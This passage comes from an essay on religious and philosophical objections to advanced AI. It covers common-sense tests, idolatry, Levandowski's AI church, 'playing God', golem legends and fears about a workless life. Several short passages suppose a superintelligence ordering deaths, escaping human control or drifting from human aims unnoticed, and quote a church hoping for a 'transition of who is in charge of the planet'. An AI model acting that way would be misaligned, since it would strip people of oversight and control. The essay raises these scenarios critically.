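Marks's claim about ambiguity already had a standard test when he made it. In the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Readers see this at once because they know about trophies and suitcases. Researchers collected sentences like these, called Winograd schemas, as a test of common sense. In a 2016 contest the best program did little better than guessing. By 2019 programs were getting about 90 per cent right, and in 2022 Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including the prominent AI sceptic Gary Marcus, published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

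They did not think the programs had acquired common sense, but concluded that the test was easier to pass without it than its designers had hoped. That is plausible, because many of the sentences contain clues that a program can pick up from a lot of text. Mind Matters also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says the mistakes in AI-written proofs can be subtle but, once spotted, so stupid that "no human would have actually made that mistake". Common sense may therefore still be a weakness. But Salvo's *Siri, Am I Just a Meat Computer?*, an approving account of Marks's book, lists common sense and a sense of humour among the things "forever beyond the capacity of machines". A weakness that shrinks every year is poor evidence that machines will never overcome it.

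Larson's remark about conversation fared worse. ChatGPT appeared the year after his book, and its makers relied mostly on techniques that existed when he was writing. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's imitation game with five-minute conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

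His broader claim about abduction is harder to assess. Larson could say that chatbots imitate the results of abduction by doing induction on an enormous quantity of text. If so, induction can do far more than he thought, and the lack of a theory of abduction was not the obstacle he took it for, because engineers didn't program the ability in. Mathematics is also a problem for his claim. Lean checks a proof by deduction, but a person or program first has to guess which strange construction might work, and that looks a lot like abduction. His best reply is that a computer can mark every guess in mathematics right or wrong, but can't do the same for guesses about why a street is wet.

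The forecasts about work have been more accurate so far. As Marks predicted, there are still lawyers, doctors and design engineers, and as Richards predicted, machines have not made human work obsolete. This is weak support for either forecast. Licensing laws and clients who want someone they can hold liable would keep lawyers in business for a while even if the software were better, and too little time has passed to confirm a claim about what will "ever" happen.

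### Moving the limit, and staying put

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will change their minds when it does the next thing. The sceptic in his parody did deny it, and won't change their mind when the next thing happens. He isn't writing about religious people in particular. He says that twenty years ago, his most conservative colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved the great open problems of mathematics.

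Some people stop predicting what machines can't do and say that those abilities were never the point. The mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that theorems and proofs were always "the residue of the work, not its product", and that the product is human understanding. This is a respectable view of mathematics that no machine's proof could refute, and the unreadable proof that Moshkovitz describes gives it some support.

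Marks gave ground when he praised the unit distance result, and he moved the limit when he asked for vertical innovation. He had also left room to treat creativity as a claim about what machines are. In 2022 Mind Matters quoted him as saying that "properly defined, creativity, sentience, and understanding" are among the things machines will never duplicate. A definition that required conscious experience would make him right whatever machines produce. IEEE SMC (2026), an engineering society, published a summary of his case in January in which AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding", without mentioning definitions.

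Not everyone who now makes a nature claim has retreated to it. Ross and Searle both granted decades ago that a machine's answers might be as good as ours. Lennox said in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, that machines simulate intelligence without having it. None of them has to explain away a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none of them said that a machine couldn't produce one. Nobody has disproved Marks's claim that a computer can't taste a lemon, either.

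## Idolatry and playing God

A believer can accept that an AI has superhuman abilities and still object to how people treat it or to the ambition of building it. Idolatry concerns what people worship or trust, while playing God concerns what they make or try to become. Writers often conflate the two, but a person can be guilty of only one. Someone who prays to a company's chatbot didn't build it, and an engineer can build a superintelligence and regard it only as a tool. Changing our attitude to the machine could cure idolatry, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks nobody should have built it.

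### The calf, the psalm and the carpenter

In Exodus 32, Moses stays on Mount Sinai so long that the Israelites give up on him. They ask his brother Aaron to make them gods "who shall go before us", and he melts their gold earrings into a calf. Aaron then announces a feast to the LORD, so the people may have thought they were honouring the right God in the wrong way. Their leader had disappeared, and they wanted guidance from something they could see.

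Psalm 115 mocks idols for having mouths that do not speak and eyes that do not see. It adds that the people who make idols become like them, as do "all who trust in them". The mention of trust gives believers a reason to apply the charge of idolatry to more than kneeling and praying. In Isaiah 44, a carpenter cuts down a tree, burns half of it for warmth and cooking, carves the rest into a god, and asks it to save him.

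In these passages, the prophets object to idols because people made them, because they can't do anything, and because the honour they receive belongs to God. All three objections apply to a wooden idol, so the prophets never had to say which mattered most. A superintelligence would also be made by people, but it could act, so the second objection wouldn't apply to it.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* applies the biblical charge of idolatry to AI in paragraphs 104 to 107. It argues that some people who have drifted away from religion look to AI for meaning or fulfilment that only communion with God can give. Idolatry, on this account, is putting something we have made in God's place, and AI is a fallible human product, "a pale reflection of humanity". If we treat it as an "Other" greater than ourselves, with which to share our existence and responsibilities, we risk creating a substitute for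 God. The document adds that people who do this are really worshipping humanity, which becomes "enslaved to its own work".

### A church without a congregation

The best-known attempt at literal worship of AI is Way of the Future, a church registered in California in 2015 by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had helped found Google's self-driving car project. In a filing, he dedicated the church to the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in Axios, *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down*, 2021).

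Levandowski's church was barely active. Valentino (2024), in *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that American tax records show no activities, income or spending between 2015 and 2017. Levandowski wrote bylaws that kept him in charge until he resigned or died, closed the church around the end of 2020, and gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil rights fund. In 2023 he announced a revival with "a couple thousand people". The only trace of them that Valentino could find online was a Reddit group with 342 members, including him, and he could not establish that Levandowski was involved.

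Levandowski argued in 2017 that we would have no word but "god" for something a billion times cleverer than any of us, though he granted that it would not be the kind of god that makes lightning. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, records him speaking in 2023 of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". A Christian or a Jew will answer that God is the reason the universe exists, not the cleverest thing in it, and that no amount of cleverness could make a machine God in that sense. Levandowski's machine would be closer to a god like Athena, who is a powerful being within the universe.

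The church also wanted people to share control with machines, and this political aim may matter more than its theology. In its statement of beliefs, quoted in HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision*, the church looked forward to a "peaceful and respectful transition of who is in charge of the planet".

A Reddit group of 342 people is weak evidence that people will worship AI. But most of those who raise the charge of idolatry are worried about something less literal. In The Christian Post's *Former Google exec warns AI could become idol* (2026), Vic Gundotra, who has embraced Catholicism, says the prospect keeps him up at night. His worry is presumably the less literal one.

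### Ultimate trust and everyday dependence

Clayton Chancey, in *AI Is Impressive. But It's Not Transcendent*, defines idolatry as looking to something else for what only God can provide. The idol becomes the object of a person's ultimate trust, hope or meaning, even if nobody bows to it. Martin Luther gave a similar definition long before AI. He wrote in his *Large Catechism* of 1529 that whatever your heart clings to and relies on is really your god, and he gave money as his first example.

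It is hard to say what makes trust ultimate, because people rely on created things all day. A diabetic may depend on insulin more completely than many believers depend on anything, without worshipping it. William Jones (2025), in *God, Humanity and AI*, complains that we bow to our phones more times a day than a monk can pray, but bending over an object isn't in itself worship. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, points out that nobody checks the sums of a one-dollar calculator, and calls this kind of perceived power "technological omnipotence", but people who trust a calculator's arithmetic don't ask it for forgiveness.

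These cases are presumably innocent because the trust covers one job and would end if the thing stopped doing it. Trust becomes ultimate when it covers what matters most to a person and when nothing, including the thing's failures, could overrule it. By that standard, heavy use of AI is not idolatry, though it could lead to it. Jones cites a 2025 ranking of chatbot uses in which companionship came first and "finding purpose" third. Some people seeking purpose may be asking a chatbot for what Chancey thinks only God can give, while others probably want career advice.

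### A prayer, some advice and a list of names

The Reddit group posts a weekly prayer. In one from October 2024, the speaker claims to be "an emergent intelligence born from the chaos". Reading this aloud might be worship or performance art. Asking a being for help is not in itself worship. Catholics ask dead saints to pray for them, and distinguish this from the adoration they reserve for God. People also constantly ask chatbots for help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. The charge of idolatry begins when someone asks the machine for what a believer thinks only God can grant, such as the forgiveness of sins or eternal life, and expects to get it.

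By the same test, using AI to write a prayer to God isn't idolatry. Jay Cooper, a pastor in Texas, had ChatGPT write a Sunday service in 2023. He told Valentino the result "lacked soul", but he thinks God can speak through technology.

Moral advice is a harder case. Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself* reports that Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in Vallejo, has made "an AI digital doppelganger" to guide members of his church when he is unavailable. If a member asks it whether to report a dishonest employer and then thinks the answer over, she is treating it as she might treat a sensible aunt. If she obeys without thinking, she is foolish but not obviously idolatrous, since people defer to priests and rabbis in much the same way. A Catholic will say that God gave the priest his authority and that nobody gave any to the chatbot. That is a fair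 distinction, but it makes the chatbot a false prophet rather than a false god. The same is true of the chatbot that Jones describes, which a church in Lucerne let answer questions as if it were Jesus.

The woman comes closer to idolatry if she starts to think that an action is right *because* the machine recommended it, and that there is nothing further to appeal to. She has then given the machine the place that many believers give to God's will. The Vatican objects to unthinking obedience for a different reason. It insists that only a human person can be morally responsible, and quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who wrote that "it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

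A government might defer to a machine for ordinary reasons. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor in a suburb of Tokyo and came third. *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* (Wendland, 2022), a published talk from a Catholic congress, describes his promise to let AI make the important decisions. When journalists asked voters in several countries why they might vote for an AI, they said it would be fairer and less corrupt than a politician and would not need a pension. These reasons are not religious, and deferring to a machine because of them is no more idolatrous than letting a central bank set interest rates.

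Uyar describes a scenario in which a superintelligence ends a famine or prevents a war, so people give it more authority, and each success makes its next decision harder to question. One day it announces "100 names to kill tomorrow for the greater good of future generations". If politicians carry out the order because they assume it must know something they don't, he says, the result resembles a "technocratic theocracy", in which technical experts stand between the people and a power whose reasons nobody can explain.

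In Genesis 22, Abraham prepares to kill his son because God has told him to. Believers have argued about the story for centuries, but those who defend Abraham do so on the ground that the command came from God. Ministers who would obey a machine as Abraham obeyed God give it a kind of obedience that only God could have a right to. The charge of idolatry applies once they stop asking for reasons and would count any outcome as proof of the machine's wisdom. Even if they never pray, they are much better examples of idolaters than Levandowski's followers, who could ignore their god whenever they liked.

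### An idol that could help

Isaiah's mockery depends on the idol's uselessness. The carpenter says "Deliver me" to a piece of firewood. Two chapters later, Isaiah adds that an idol cannot answer a man who cries to it or save him from his trouble. In chapter 41, God tests the idols' power by challenging them to predict the future or do anything at all, good or bad, and they fail.

A superintelligence could forecast harvests and epidemics, would answer whenever anyone cried out to it, and might cure someone's cancer.

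A superintelligence that passed Isaiah's test would not thereby be a god. If a real god can foretell and save, then something that can do neither isn't a god, but it doesn't follow that anything that can do both is one. Still, Isaiah's mockery of the man who begs a log to save him would not work against a man who begs a superintelligence to save his daughter, because he may be doing the best thing he can.

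Chancey is unequivocal that Isaiah's idol would still have been an idol even if it could talk, see and reason. In his view, idols were wrong because they were created, not merely because they lacked abilities. He thinks a more capable idol is, if anything, "a more seductive one".

Chancey's revised objection survives on biblical grounds far older than AI, although a critic might suspect Chancey of revising it because the original is about to fail. The biblical writers condemn the worship of useful things as well as useless ones. In Deuteronomy 4, Moses forbids the Israelites to worship the sun, which ripens their barley. In Deuteronomy 13, he tells them not to listen to a prophet who recommends other gods, even if the prophet offers a sign that comes true. The best example is the bronze serpent, which healed people and still became an idol. Moses makes it on God's instructions in Numbers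 21, and people with snakebites look at it and live. Centuries later, in 2 Kings 18, King Hezekiah breaks it to pieces because people have been burning incense to it.

It is less clear why being created should matter. The Vatican quotes the Book of Wisdom, in which the craftsman is "better than the objects he worships since he has life". This argument is harder to apply to a superintelligence. Chancey concedes that AI's outputs may already exceed any individual's on several measures, but maintains that AI "cannot out-be" its source. That is a claim about AI's nature, and the Book of Wisdom's reason would not apply to a machine that turned out to be alive. Makers are also not always better than what they make, since some children are better than their parents.

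Believers have a better reason not to worship a superintelligence. If God made everything, then a superintelligence, however capable, depends on him for its existence, as do its designers and the silicon in its chips. It might deserve thanks, as a nurse does, but not the thanks we would owe to the source of everything.

But this standard forbids only worship, and gives almost no guidance about how far to rely on a superintelligence. The Israelites bitten by snakes were right to look at the bronze serpent to be healed. Likewise, a devout government could hand its whole economy to a superintelligence without committing idolatry, as long as it worshipped only God.

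The Vatican's claim that humanity ends up worshipping itself could fill part of this gap, because it draws attention to the people behind the machine. Wendland notes that there was a real man with a political agenda behind the robot on Matsuda's posters. Levandowski, who meant to lead his church for life, would have spoken for its god. Where somebody controls the machine, trusting it may amount to trusting that person. The claim fits less well if the superintelligence has escaped human control, because anyone who obeyed it would not be obeying a human.

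### If there is no God to offend

Idolatry means giving something else the worship that belongs to God, so the charge has no force for an atheist. Some of AI's admirers go further and propose that AI take God's place. In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Gregory Kaebnick quotes a founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers, who says that AI "displaces God". Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi who taught Epstein, used to say that he had always denied there was a God but "never said there wouldn't be one in the future".

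Kaebnick answers the man from AGI House without relying on religion. He borrows a puzzle from Plato's *Euthyphro*: are good things good because God chooses them, or does God choose them because they are good? Many believers reject the question because they think God and goodness are inseparable. But we can easily imagine an AI choosing something terrible, and its choice would not make that thing good. Even people who regarded AI as a god would therefore need another standard for judging its actions, and because "blind acceptance is dangerous," as Kaebnick writes, they would have reason to regulate it.

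Two faults therefore remain when we take God out of the charge. One is misplaced trust, or trusting a machine more than its reliability justifies, which better machines would fix. The other is surrendered judgement, or no longer checking whether the machine deserves the trust. Better machines would make this worse, because people check less when they seldom find errors. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a version of the second fault in *God & Golem, Inc.* in 1964. He suspected that people who adore machines often want to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device they can't fully understand and presume to be objective.

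Surrendering judgement isn't always a fault. If a superintelligence judged better than we do, overruling it could lead to deaths. Airline passengers defer to the pilot, but other people, including air accident investigators, can judge pilots. If nobody could tell any longer whether a superintelligence was governing well, nobody would notice if its aims had drifted away from ours. It may be reasonable for any one person to defer to it but reckless for everybody to do so at once. Uyar recommends teaching critical thinking, making AI systems transparent and preventing any one company from monopolising them, though he doubts these measures would be enough.

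In one respect, the secular standard is stricter than the religious one. A secular critic would condemn even a devout government that hands its economy over to an AI and stops checking the results, but would not object to someone who worships a well-supervised computer and harms nobody.

### Whose power?

"Playing God" can mean taking a power that belongs to God alone, or using enormous power without God's knowledge and goodness. The second worry is a prediction of harm that an atheist can share, and it has often been a large part of the complaint. In 1980, leaders of American Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering and warned him about "those who would play God". They feared people who would try to correct the human race to fit their own vision of it.

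The charge that AI's builders are taking God's power is awkward because nobody can take anything from an omnipotent God. Turing said that building thinking machines would usurp God's power no more than having children does. Any theological offence must therefore lie in the builders' aims or attitude.

The Tower of Babel story supports this. In Genesis 11, people who share one language decide to build a city and a tower that reaches heaven, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered over the earth. God remarks that "nothing that they propose to do will now be impossible for them", confuses their language and scatters them, and they stop building. God hadn't forbidden towers, so interpreters disagree about what the builders did wrong. Many say it was pride. Others say the builders wanted to stay put when God had told people to fill the earth, and others see a warning about too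 much power under single control.

These readings have different consequences for AI. A humble engineer could build the same machine without blame if the sin was pride, but not if the problem was concentrated power.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo uses the story of Babel as a warning for the age of AI, but he doesn't tell engineers to stop building AI. According to Kaebnick, he denies that AI is "inherently evil", says humanity faces "a pivotal choice" about it, and wants to keep its power out of the hands of a very small and very rich group. In paragraphs 112 to 129, he argues that the human limits transhumanists want to overcome have value, and that technology cannot save us.

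### Limits and salvation

Leo's belief that people often flourish through their limitations is plausible. Illness can teach patience, and most of us would have fewer close friends if we never needed anyone. Yet the Catholic Church also runs thousands of hospitals, and it doesn't want people to stay ill so that they can learn patience. Because Leo says only that people "often" flourish this way, he can welcome the removal of some limits, but he then needs a way to tell which ones.

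One possibility is to distinguish healing a person from replacing what a person is. Glasses restore normal sight, whereas uploading a mind to a computer would discard the body. In a footnote to *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican similarly accuses transhumanists of treating the body as an obstacle. That objection is reasonable against uploading, but weaker against a drug that lets people live to 200 in their own bodies. A transhumanist could add that people seldom miss the limits they have escaped, such as their vulnerability to smallpox.

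Christians can't object to the wish to escape death, because they hope to escape it themselves. Chancey calls the transhumanists' desires "the right longings pointed in the wrong direction". The disagreement is largely about where the new body comes from. Ted Peters (2025), in *Technological Salvation?*, quotes Nathan Mladin of the British think tank Theos, who contrasts the transhumanist, for whom the body is a project to complete, with the Christian, who looks forward to receiving an imperishable body as a gift.

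But a gift from God can come through human work. The dicasteries themselves cite Sirach 38:6, where God gives people skill "that he might be glorified in his marvelous works". The skill in that passage is medicine, and the author has just told his readers to honour the doctor. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist whom Epstein interviewed, goes much further, saying that the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity, an expected moment when progress accelerates beyond our control, are in his mind "the same thing". Jones reports that Gerrit Gong, a leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, wants religious groups to teach people that AI is not and cannot be God. The two positions are compatible, since Cannon could regard the technology as God's instrument. Cannon's example shows at least that religious belief doesn't always lead people to reject transhumanism.

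The argument about salvation depends on what we need saving from. Christians say it is sin, which Chancey describes as a condition of the heart and not a bug that a later version will patch. A superintelligence could cure every disease without making anyone forgive their brother. The physicist Adam Becker, whom Peters quotes, reaches a similar conclusion without any doctrine of sin, arguing that global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war are "social problems, requiring social solutions".

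A transhumanist may reply that the two sides mean different things by "salvation". If it means reconciliation with God, no machine could provide it, but engineers don't usually promise that. If it means an end to illness, poverty and death, whether technology can provide it is an empirical question that no doctrine settles. Leo's criticism is strongest against people who confuse the two meanings and expect that a life without illness or death would also be free of guilt or cruelty.

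### Created co-creators

Philip Hefner, an American Lutheran theologian, gave a now standard reply to the charge of playing God. In *The Human Factor* (1993) he calls human beings "God's created co-creators". As created beings, we depend on God and on the evolution through which he made us, but we are also co-creators because God made us free to make new things. On this view, creating is part of our purpose, and refusing to create could be as much a failure as creating badly.

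Hefner thinks our purpose is to bring about the future that is most wholesome for the nature that gave birth to us, including the rest of humanity. A superintelligence that restored the oceans might meet that standard, but one that wiped us out would not. His reply therefore removes the blanket prohibition, but we still have to predict what the machine would do.

Some theologians object to the whole idea that humans create alongside God. Stanley Hauerwas, an American Protestant, attacked it in 1983, after Pope John Paul II had used similar language about human work. Hauerwas thought the good news in Genesis was that God had finished creating the world and did not need us to complete it. A defender could answer that God can work with us without needing us, just as a father can let his daughter stir the cake mixture when he could have managed without her.

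The Vatican still describes science and technology as part of our "collaboration" with God in perfecting the visible creation, and calls technological progress part of God's plan. In paragraph 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, just before he criticises transhumanism, Leo presents developers as sharing in creation, so he can hardly think that building powerful AI is a trespass in itself. The difference between sharing in God's work and usurping it seems to depend on the builders' purpose and whether they remember that they are creatures too. A company could in principle meet those conditions and still build a superintelligence. This teaching therefore doesn't support the view that making a superior mind is always a usurpation, however humble and careful its makers.

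### The golem

The Babylonian Talmud includes a story about an artificial man (Sanhedrin 65b). The fourth-century rabbi Rava teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and that only sin prevents them. He then makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man, gets no answer, realises he is artificial and tells him to return to dust. Later tradition calls such a creature a golem, from a Hebrew word for something unformed. Nobody in the passage accuses Rava of playing God. If anything, his ability to create is a sign of his closeness to God, nearly the reverse of the Babel story.

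Rabbi Zeira recognised the golem because it did not speak. An ancient Aramaic translation of Genesis has Adam become "a speaking spirit" when God breathes into him, and many commentators took speech as a mark of the human soul. Zeira would have had more difficulty identifying a chatbot this way. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi, whose family claimed an ancestor who had made a golem, considered whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided that it could not, partly because Zeira would surely not have destroyed one that could serve this purpose. Ashkenazi questioned the golem's status but took for granted that a pious man might make one.

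The later legends express more anxiety about golems. In the best-known, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem as a servant. It runs wild, and he stops it by removing the holy name that keeps it alive, much as someone might switch off a machine that was out of control. The historian Gershom Scholem had this legend in mind in 1965 when he named a new computer at Rehovot in Israel "Golem Aleph", or Golem Number One. He told the computer and its maker to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

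Scholem also retold a medieval version in which the danger is idolatry. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man with the Hebrew words for "God is truth" on his forehead. The man scrapes off one letter, which leaves "God is dead". When Jeremiah asks why, the man tells a story about a great architect whose pupils learned his secrets and undercut his prices, until people stopped honouring the master and went to the pupils. Now that Jeremiah and his son can make a man, he says, people will decide that there is no God in the world except these two. He tells them how to unmake him, and they do. Jeremiah concludes that people should study such arts to learn how powerful the Creator is, but should not practise them.

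## The fear that a life of leisure will ruin us

Rabbi Loew made his golem to be a servant, and the legend is frightening because the servant runs wild. Some religious writers would be nearly as worried if it had behaved itself. Suppose that superintelligent machines do all our work well and obediently, everyone has plenty to live on, and nobody prays to the machines. These writers think we would still be in trouble, because there would be nothing left that we needed to do. Spelled out, the argument runs:

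1. Superintelligent machines will remove the need for human work.
2. Work forms people's character and skills, and ties them to others.
3. Most people would find nothing else that did this as well.
4. So without work, most people would decline.

The fear that leisure will ruin us is a factual prediction, though calling a change in someone's character a decline requires a moral standard. The prediction depends on the assumption, which objectors seldom state, that nothing else would form character as well as work does. Religious objectors often add a theological premise, that God made human beings to work. If so, a life without work falls short of its purpose even if the person living it is healthy, skilled and cheerful, and no study of the unemployed could show otherwise.

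### Work before the Fall

In Genesis 2:15 God puts the first man in the garden of Eden "to till it and keep it", with no mention of wages. Adam and Eve don't disobey until the next chapter, where God then curses the ground and tells Adam that he will eat by the sweat of his face. On the usual reading, work is therefore older than sin, and only its hardship is a punishment. A machine that removed the hardship would then be a mercy, but one that removed the work itself would take away something God gave people before they sinned.

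Saint Benedict's sixth-century rule, the most influential for Western monks, gave work a place beside prayer. Its chapter on labour, *Of the Daily Work* (Christian Classics Ethereal Library), begins "Idleness is the enemy of the soul". In summer the monks work from early morning until about the fourth hour, read until the sixth, rest after their meal, then work again until evening prayer. If poverty forces them to bring in the harvest themselves, they should not be downcast, because living by the work of their own hands makes them "monks in truth".

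But Benedict's remedy for idleness is reading as well as labour. On Sundays his monks read, except those who have other duties and those who can't or won't read, who are given work. He feared empty hours, and people who like books could still fill theirs if a superintelligence did their work. A. Trevor Sutton, in Christianity Today's *Agentic AI Isn’t Laborsaving If You Don’t Know How to Sabbath* (2026), mentions that Benedictines of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries built labour-saving machines, which gave them more time for worship.

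The Protestant Reformers extended the idea of a religious calling to ordinary jobs. *AI and the Protestant Vision of Spirituality, Work, and Technology* (Dyer, 2026) follows the sociologist Max Weber's account of this change. The Reformers believed that nobody could earn salvation by good works, but that a cobbler could thank God for it by making good shoes. Dyer, a theologian at Dallas Theological Seminary, counts AI among God's good gifts and hopes it will reduce dehumanising labour. He also fears that without guardrails it can "easily sever humans from their sense of vocational calling".

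In paragraph 154 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo warns of "forced inactivity", a phrase that fits a laid-off machinist better than a contented pensioner. A writer for the Catholic website Catholic Stand, in an article also called *Magnifica Humanitas*, complains that the pope never gets beyond unemployment and fair pay, the categories of the 1891 and 1981 encyclicals on labour, and so offers "a defense of jobs" that AI may be making obsolete. The writer wanted him to start from Genesis and describe stewardship, care and worship as work that could outlast paid labour.

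This is a fair complaint, but the remedy weakens the objection to superintelligence. If tilling and keeping can mean looking after a garden or a sick neighbour without pay, then machines that abolish employment don't abolish work in the sense that matters. The writer also says losing work erodes a person's identity, but this can't mean a loss of dignity, since Leo teaches that dignity does not rest on what a person can do.

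### The noonday demon

Acedia, which English Bibles and catechisms usually call sloth, is the religious name for what idleness is supposed to do to us. It is an odd choice, because the hermits who first described it, in the Egyptian desert in the fourth century, were not worried about laziness. DeYoung explains in *Sloth* that the Greek word means a lack of care. One of the hermits, Evagrius, blamed acedia on a demon that made a monk dislike his cell and his way of life, reminded him of his family, and showed him how many years he still had to get through, until he wanted to run away.

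Aquinas, in the *Summa Theologica*, defined acedia as sorrow about a spiritual good when that good is divine. The slothful person finds God's friendship a burden and is sad to have been offered it. Aquinas distinguishes this from disliking toil, because someone who avoids prayer only because it is tiring wants to be comfortable, as a glutton does. He also says that monks suffer most from acedia around midday, when they have been fasting and the sun is hot.

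Acedia, the inability to be still with God, can lead a person to lie in bed or to take on a second job. DeYoung, a philosopher, thinks that as religious belief faded, people kept the name sloth only for the idleness and came to see the restless activity as a virtue called diligence. She quotes Henry Ford: "Work is our sanity, our self-respect, our salvation." She argues that by the older standard, a model employee is as likely to be slothful as a layabout. She calls parts of this history speculative, but if she is roughly right, some of the dread of a life without jobs comes from industrial-age ideas about work rather than from the desert monks' teaching on acedia.

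Christopher Reilly, an American Catholic theologian, has made the fullest case that AI encourages this vice. He published an article on it in 2023 and a book, *AI and Sin*, in 2025. The link between the machine and the vice, in his account, is instrumental rationality, which means looking for the most efficient way to get something without asking whether it is worth getting. In Catholic World Report's *Instrumentality in Sin and Silicon*, he argues in stages:

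1. AI systems work by finding efficient means to goals that somebody else has set.
2. People who use them all day pick up the same habit.
3. People with this habit stop thinking about what their lives are for, so they get less joy from God and other ultimate goods.
4. In their anxiety and sadness they may come to resent those goods as a burden, and that is acedia.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write his wife an anniversary letter, and in ten seconds he gets a better letter than he would have written in an hour. He has saved an hour if the purpose was to produce a nice letter, but he has missed the purpose if it was to spend an hour thinking about his wife. Reilly worries that a person who takes enough of these shortcuts loses the ability to notice the difference.

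That seems a real danger, but the later stages of the argument have much less support. Reilly cites research in which writers who used AI produced stories that were better on average but more alike, and reports that employees feel pressure to keep up the output they achieved when they first had AI tools. These findings concern sameness and stress, and don't show that anyone came to resent God. People have also long used shopping lists and train timetables without obvious spiritual harm, so he needs a reason why AI is worse. His best one is that people also use AI for friendship, writing and moral advice, where the means matter as much as the result.

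The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters reviewed the book in Patheos' *AI and Sin* (2025) and suggested reversing the claim. "AI does not establish acedia," he wrote, but gives people who are already slothful a new way to express their sloth. To decide between the two men, someone would have to follow the same people before and after they started using AI.

Reilly's argument isn't really about leisure. His users are mostly at work, and many are busier than before. If he is right, AI could cause acedia without anyone losing a job, and a person who stopped both working and using the chatbot might recover.

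### Rest as the purpose of work

An older tradition holds that the purpose of work is leisure. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that "leisure is better than occupation and is its end". By leisure he meant activity worth doing for its own sake, such as philosophy or listening to music. He distinguished this from amusement, which he considered a medicine for tired people, to be taken in suitable doses. He also thought that paid jobs "absorb and degrade the mind", a view that was easier to hold in a city where slaves did much of the work. Elsewhere in the *Politics* he remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not need slaves.

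Aristotle also considered a problem much like that of a machine that does everything better. He asks why children should learn to play music when they could simply listen to professionals, who will always play better. He answers that playing affects the character in a way that listening doesn't, and that people who have never played are poor judges of those who do. He adds that children should stop well short of a professional standard. Nobody needs the child's playing, so a superintelligent AI that played better would not remove these reasons for learning.

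Aquinas adapted this for Christians. In *Question 182. The active life in comparison with the contemplative life* (New Advent), he ranks contemplation above action, partly because it "consists in leisure and rest". He cites the story in Luke in which Martha does the housework while her sister Mary listens to Jesus, who says that Mary has chosen the better part.

Yet Aquinas doesn't think everyone is ready for Mary's life of contemplation. He quotes Pope Gregory the Great on restless people who "labor all the more" when they have no work to do, because their thoughts torment them. Aquinas says active work prepares such people for contemplation by calming the passions that get in the way. Gregory also held that nobody gets to heaven while neglecting good that they could do. So the greatest authority on the side of leisure partly agrees with the objectors. Sudden free time would suit some people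 and be very bad for others.

The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper updated the tradition in *Leisure the Basis of Culture*, which appeared in German in 1948. He attacks the world of "total work", where people are valuable only as functionaries. For Pieper, leisure is an attitude of receptive calm, in which someone can look at a rose or a sleeping child without wanting to do anything about it. He distinguishes this from a break, which he says is "there for the sake of work" because it restores us so that we can do more of it, in a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (2015).

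Pieper calls a person a proletarian if the process of work uses up their whole life. This may happen because they own no property and have to live by their labour, because a totalitarian state compels them, or because they are inwardly empty, so even a well-paid executive can be a proletarian. By this definition, losing a job doesn't stop someone from being a proletarian. Pieper says that giving people the opportunity for leisure does good only if they are capable of it. Someone whose life has shrunk to a job would probably fill an endless holiday with distractions.

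For Pieper, then, the danger is distraction, not rest. He and the objectors might both expect many people to spend their free years badly, but Pieper would blame what a working life had made of them, while the objectors would blame the lack of work. The objectors want to preserve jobs, whereas Pieper wants people to learn how to do without them. In *Frye’s Review of Joseph Pieper’s Leisure*, the Canadian critic Northrop Frye says that Pieper also needs a theory of how leisure returns to active life and informs it, since in Christianity contemplation and charity are ultimately the same.

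Pieper notes that the Church is the only institution in the world that forbids useful work on certain days. Its Sunday rest derives from the Jewish Sabbath, which Exodus 20 extends to servants, foreigners and animals. Sutton applies this to AI agents, programs that carry out whole projects on their own. He wants us to let them rest for our sake, not theirs, because someone whose agents are earning money on Sunday will spend the day checking on them. The Jewish theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel wrote in 1951 that the weekdays exist for the sake of the Sabbath, not the other way around.

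But the same commandment says "Six days you shall labor", and what a Sabbath would be in a week with no working days is hard to say. Christians and Jews do have an idea of an endless Sabbath, but they usually place it in the world to come. Michael DeLashmutt, an Episcopal priest, points to this idea in Religion News Service's *Faith's answer to AI*, where he calls rest the purpose of creation.

Even Catholicism has no single view of work. *Idle Hands and the Omega Point* (2018), a book chapter on automation, distinguishes three Catholic theologies of work. Levi Checketts explains them in AI and Faith's *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and Christian Work in a Post-Labor Society*.

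| What work is | Associated with | What automation would do |
|---|---|---|
| A punishment for Adam's sin that keeps us out of mischief | Augustine's doctrine of original sin; Thomas Malthus | Invite vice |
| A dignified calling | Catholic social teaching | Take away chances to glorify God and serve others |
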